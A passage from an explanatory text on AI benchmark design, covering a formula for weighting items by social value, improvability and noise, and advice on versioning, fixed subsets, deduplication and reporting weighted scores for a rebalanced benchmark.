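Here w is the value to society of improving on the item, x is how much improvement a given amount of effort produces, s is the variance of the result, and r is the lab's dislike of risk. For example, when w = 1 and r = 1, an item that is easy to improve and has little noise (x = 1, s = 0.25) gets a weight of 0.8. With more noise (s = 1), the weight falls to 0.5. If the item is also hard to improve (x = 0.25), it falls to 0.2. With no noise (s = 0), the weight would equal w however hard the item was to improve.

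With many items, the same work may improve several at once, and their noise may be related. The formula becomes

v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹ M w

where v and w are now lists with one entry per item, the matrix M records how easily effort improves the items, separately and together, and Σ records their variances and how they vary together.

Haupt and colleagues estimated the three properties for items from OLMES, a collection that includes MMLU. They based social value on a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they wanted AI to take over or help with. By that measure, every mathematics item they compared was worse than at least one general-knowledge item. A designer who cared most about scientific discovery might well reach the opposite conclusion. They estimated improvability from models with 4 billion parameters and noise from models with 410 million, both tiny by current standards. They did not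 calculate final weights, which would require choosing a value for r.

The proposal works best for benchmarks that developers actively try to improve on. It is a poor way to choose between existing models. If no developer knows how to make models better at scopal ambiguities, the formula gives those items a low weight, even if users often write such sentences and get wrong answers.

### Reporting a rebalanced benchmark

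A benchmark with new items is a new test and needs a new version number. Suppose the designers of the 1,000-item benchmark add 450 rare items and, to measure the effect of item origin, 100 common ones. Model X's micro-average falls from 87.5% to 73.9%, although X hasn't changed. If its old score stays on the leaderboard, a newer model that scores 80% on version 2 will look worse than X even though it is better. Leaderboard maintainers should never compare totals from different versions. They should rerun the older models on the new version or list them separately.

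Using the same weights for both versions doesn't fully solve the problem, because the added items may be easier than the originals. The designers should therefore keep the original 1,000 items as a fixed subset, with the same answer key and scoring method, and report results on it separately. They can then also compare new models with ones that can no longer be rerun. The fixed subset becomes less useful if its answers leak into training data. One sign of a leak would be that a model improves on the original items but not on new ones of similar difficulty.

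When the new items come from other datasets, the designers should also remove duplicates, which would otherwise count twice. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* found 285 pairs of nearly identical items across its English benchmarks, most of them exact copies.

Every report should include the version, the weights, the reason for them, and the score and number of items for each category. If the added items turn out to be as hard as the originals, the results for version 2 could look like this:

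| Category | Original items | Added items | Weight | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 950 | 100 | 95% | 90% (88–92%) | 86% (84–88%) |
| Rare | 50 | 450 | 5% | 40% (36–44%) | 60% (56–64%) |
| Weighted total | 1,000 | 550 | 100% | 87.5% | 84.7% |

Readers who disagree with the weights can replace them. Someone who expects 10% of requests to be the rare kind would get 85.0% for X and 83.4% for Y, and someone who expects 20% would get 80.0% and 80.8%.
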